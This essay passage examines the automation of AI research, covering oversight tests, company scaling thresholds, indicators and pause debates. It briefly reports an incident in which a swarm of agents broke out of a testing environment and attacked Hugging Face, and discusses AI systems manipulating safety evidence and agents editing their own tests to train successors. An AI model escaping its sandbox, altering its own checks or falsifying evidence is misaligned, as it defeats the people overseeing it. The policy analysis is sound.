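The lab could test whether its human reviewer still reads plans carefully by giving her 20 that it already knows have serious flaws. If she rejects 18, she is still reading carefully, but if she rejects only two, her approval has become a formality. Even a careful human reviewer may be unnecessary, though, because an AI reviewer might catch the same flaws.

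To test that, the lab could let a random half of the plans go ahead without her review and compare the results. If one plan in 100 contains a costly mistake that only she would catch, there is a 37% chance that 100 unreviewed plans contain no such mistake. The lab would need about 300 unreviewed plans to have a 95% chance of including at least one. It would also be wise to use cheap experiments for the trial, but the results may be weak evidence about decisions on large training runs.

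Anthropic ran a related test of judgment using 129 moments from real research sessions in early 2026 when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

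These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the comparison favoured Claude. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. People's judgment therefore still seemed to matter in the spring. Repeating the comparison at randomly chosen moments would be more informative, especially if people also judged the answers. It would still test single steps and not the choice of a whole research programme.

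### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under the version in force since July, Anthropic can meet the threshold for automated AI research in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

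- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without much AI help, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automation, as opposed to extra staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

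Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, so two years give an 81-fold gain. To reach 81-fold in one year while compute still only tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which normally takes three years.

Only the replacement test resembles stage three, and even that test could miss it. If AI could do all the research but cost ten times as much as the staff, the lab would no longer need people, but it wouldn't meet the test because the AI would be too expensive. A lab could meet the acceleration test much earlier, while people still chose every project. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but it based this on expected acceleration, so the announcement doesn't mean that stage three has begun.

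The table gives the tests from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version). The companies may have revised them since.

| Framework | Test | Who judges | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or AI helps to double the pace of progress | Anthropic, with outside review | Security research, detailed logs of AI development, alignment tests, stronger tests of safeguards and public risk reports |
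| OpenAI, "High" level | AI helps as much as giving every researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" level | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | The same | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
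| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Google's internal review bodies | Stronger security and a safety review |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same | Stronger security still, and a safety review |

These tests could give different results for the same lab. If AI tripled the pace of progress, the lab would meet Anthropic's acceleration test but not OpenAI's fivefold one. OpenAI's threshold is higher, but reaching it has a much stricter consequence, because it requires a halt.

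Anthropic doesn't have to pause when it meets its threshold, though it says it remains free to do so. It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Under those recommendations, a developer would have to make a strong case that even its own chief executive couldn't misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. The developer would also have to show that its models are unlikely to cause one on their own, allowing for the possibility that AI systems had manipulated the evidence.

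Even the company's own plans are partly flexible. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap once it reaches the threshold, but the policy calls roadmap goals "not hard commitments". Anthropic has met at least one of them early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October it completed a system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. Its next step on the speed of research is a policy framework due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

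The main weakness of these frameworks is that each company judges itself. In February, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out an earlier version of its threshold required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, has been able to request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers, which makes it harder for Anthropic to choose a lenient one. Reviewers can also disagree with the company, as METR did when it thought the threshold might already have been crossed in July.

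OpenAI said in September that people still made the main decisions, so it had not reached full automation. But its "research intern" sounds close to the assistant described in its lower threshold. OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" that month, but the rating was for cybersecurity and doesn't show that Astra can automate AI research.

### Signs that outsiders could watch

Toner and colleagues propose 14 indicators of how far automation has gone. The table shows roughly what each indicator might look like at each of the three stages, which Toner and colleagues don't use. It combines the four kinds of benchmark into two rows.

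| Indicator | Stage one | Stage two | Stage three | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AI can complete | Hours | Days or weeks | Months | Test tasks come with a goal already chosen |
| Success on messy tasks with unclear goals | Needs constant help | Needs some correction | Needs no help | Testers tend to use tidier tasks, which are easier to score |
| Learning new skills on the job | Very little | Within a project | From one project to the next | Good notes can look like learning |
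| Benchmarks for engineering and experiments | Scores rise | Scores are very high | Scores are very high | Stages two and three look the same |
| Benchmarks for ideas and strategy | Poor scores | Mixed scores | Expert scores | Realistic tests are hard to build, and scores may rise only just before full automation |
| Research spending | Most compute tests people's ideas | More compute goes to agents | Most compute tests AI's ideas | People may have chosen the goals behind "AI's ideas" |
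| Hiring | Engineers and scientists | Fewer junior engineers | No researchers needed | A lab may keep staff it no longer needs |
| Size of delegated tasks | Small pieces of work | Whole projects | Whole research programmes | Fewer corrections may mean that nobody is checking |
| New kinds of work for people | Appear often | Appear less often | None are necessary | People may find work that research doesn't need |
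| Gap between internal and public models | Short | Possibly longer | Possibly very long | Safety concerns or sales plans can also delay a release |
| Pace of algorithmic progress | Close to the old pace | Often faster | Could be faster or slower | Extra chips also speed up progress |
| Researchers' impressions | AI helps them | They direct AI | AI doesn't need them | People misjudge how much AI helps |

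Toner and colleagues consider three of these especially valuable and easy to collect now: the length of tasks, the pace of progress and researchers' impressions. All three could give early warning that research is changing, but none would clearly distinguish stage two from stage three. Researchers' impressions come closest to doing so, if researchers notice when their corrections no longer matter.

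A better sign would be a record of how often people change the agents' goals or conclusions, and evidence of whether those changes help. Outsiders can't collect either without the company's cooperation.

Even good data may not settle the argument. Toner and colleagues describe two camps at the workshop, one expecting rapid progress and the other expecting a plateau, and each could explain away contrary evidence. If AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, the plateau camp sees a basic limit, while the rapid-progress camp sees poor software that someone will soon fix. If AI automates half the work, the rapid-progress camp expects the rest to follow, while the plateau camp replies that it was the easy half.

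The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* is working with developers on risk guidance. It finds broad agreement that systems capable of RSI need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what kind. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell RSI from routine AI development and which configurations of people, models and tools need stronger safeguards.

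Looking at the configuration is useful because the same model can be much more dangerous in one set-up than in another. If an agent can change the training recipe for a small model but can't change the tests, use more than 1,000 chip-hours or start another run, a mistake would waste little. If the lab lets the same agent change the tests, train a successor and put it in charge of the next round, a mistake could pass to later generations. An inspector could check these permissions without knowing exactly how good the agent's research judgment is. But a list of permissions could make the agent look more constrained than it is if a person has to approve each step and always says yes.

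### Getting the information out

Governments could require companies to disclose these indicators. Toner and colleagues suggest giving officials the sensitive details while publishing a more general account. They also warn that strict rules could backfire. Some workshop participants with government experience said companies already shared useful information informally, and that their lawyers might restrict this if disclosure became a legal duty. A fixed list of indicators could also become outdated quickly.

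Existing rules leave gaps. When the workshop report appeared in January 2026, neither California's law on frontier AI nor the European Union's code of practice focused on the automation of AI research. The EU's AI Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but automating a lab isn't illegal. California's law goes further by protecting some employees of frontier AI companies.

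Outside evaluators who work inside the labs might notice more than a regulator who reads reports. In his November essay, Amodei proposes that the law require such evaluators, along with risk assessments, audits, a managed pace of development and "speed limits" to prevent full RSI. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, who are supposed to have access similar to its employees'. These evaluators could see whether managers read the plans they approve. Their findings would help the public only if the company couldn't redact the important parts.

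### Calls to slow down

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or pause frontier AI work so that society and alignment research could keep up. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but it did not promise to stop.

An agreement to pause would need several labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. It would also have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. If the pause were to begin at the start of stage three, the parties would need a way to recognise that stage, which nobody yet has. A limit on the largest training runs would be easier to define, but a lab could still improve its methods with smaller runs.

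In September, a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner, and senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft published a warning about an intelligence explosion. They asked for mandatory incident reporting, independent evaluators, safety requirements for tests of powerful systems, and ways to pause some AI work (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). They said an explosion was far from certain, but that if one began, "the window for action may close".

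OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among them. Earlier that month, Kahn reports, Pachocki had said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had a shared set of safety standards. He also wanted the companies' voluntary frameworks to become mandatory, enforced by outside auditors and government agencies.

OpenAI had already slowed some of its work that summer, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning in July. Kahn links the pause to an incident in which a swarm of agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also tightened internal security after early evidence of Astra's hacking ability. The pause shows that a leading lab can stop valuable training when it sees a clear danger. It is much weaker evidence that a lab would stop because its researchers were gradually becoming unnecessary, since there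 might be no incident to react to.

### Objections to a pause

One objection to a pause is that it would favour the companies already ahead. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) calls it "pretty convenient" for Anthropic if its competitors stop while it goes on earning billions from its existing models. A smaller company might have nothing to sell until its next model is ready. This is a good reason not to let the leaders write the rules alone, but it doesn't show that their warnings are wrong. If only one company paused, however, its rivals could overtake it.

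Cheating would also be hard to detect. Anthropic itself says that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that the chips have many other uses. A country or company that secretly continued could gain the lead. Rivals have verified agreements before, such as the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but Anthropic notes that such verification systems took decades to build. Automated research might be even harder to verify than training, because inspectors would have to know what the AI agents were working on as well as how many chips were running.

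Governments may not want to stop either. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the US National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. A government that uses frontier AI against its rivals has reason to fear falling behind.

Slowing down has drawbacks even if everyone complies. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* points out that better AI could bring economic growth and new cures, and that "pacing", the term used in the July letter from lab employees, could mean many different policies. A two-week stop to repair security would have far smaller drawbacks than a ban on training for several years.

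Other critics think the companies are doing too little. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic in November for racing towards AI that can build itself. Amodei's proposed speed limits are partly an answer to this concern. They would also let regulators limit the pace of progress without first agreeing on whether people were still necessary. But regulators would have to measure the pace quickly enough to act, and test scores lag behind the research.
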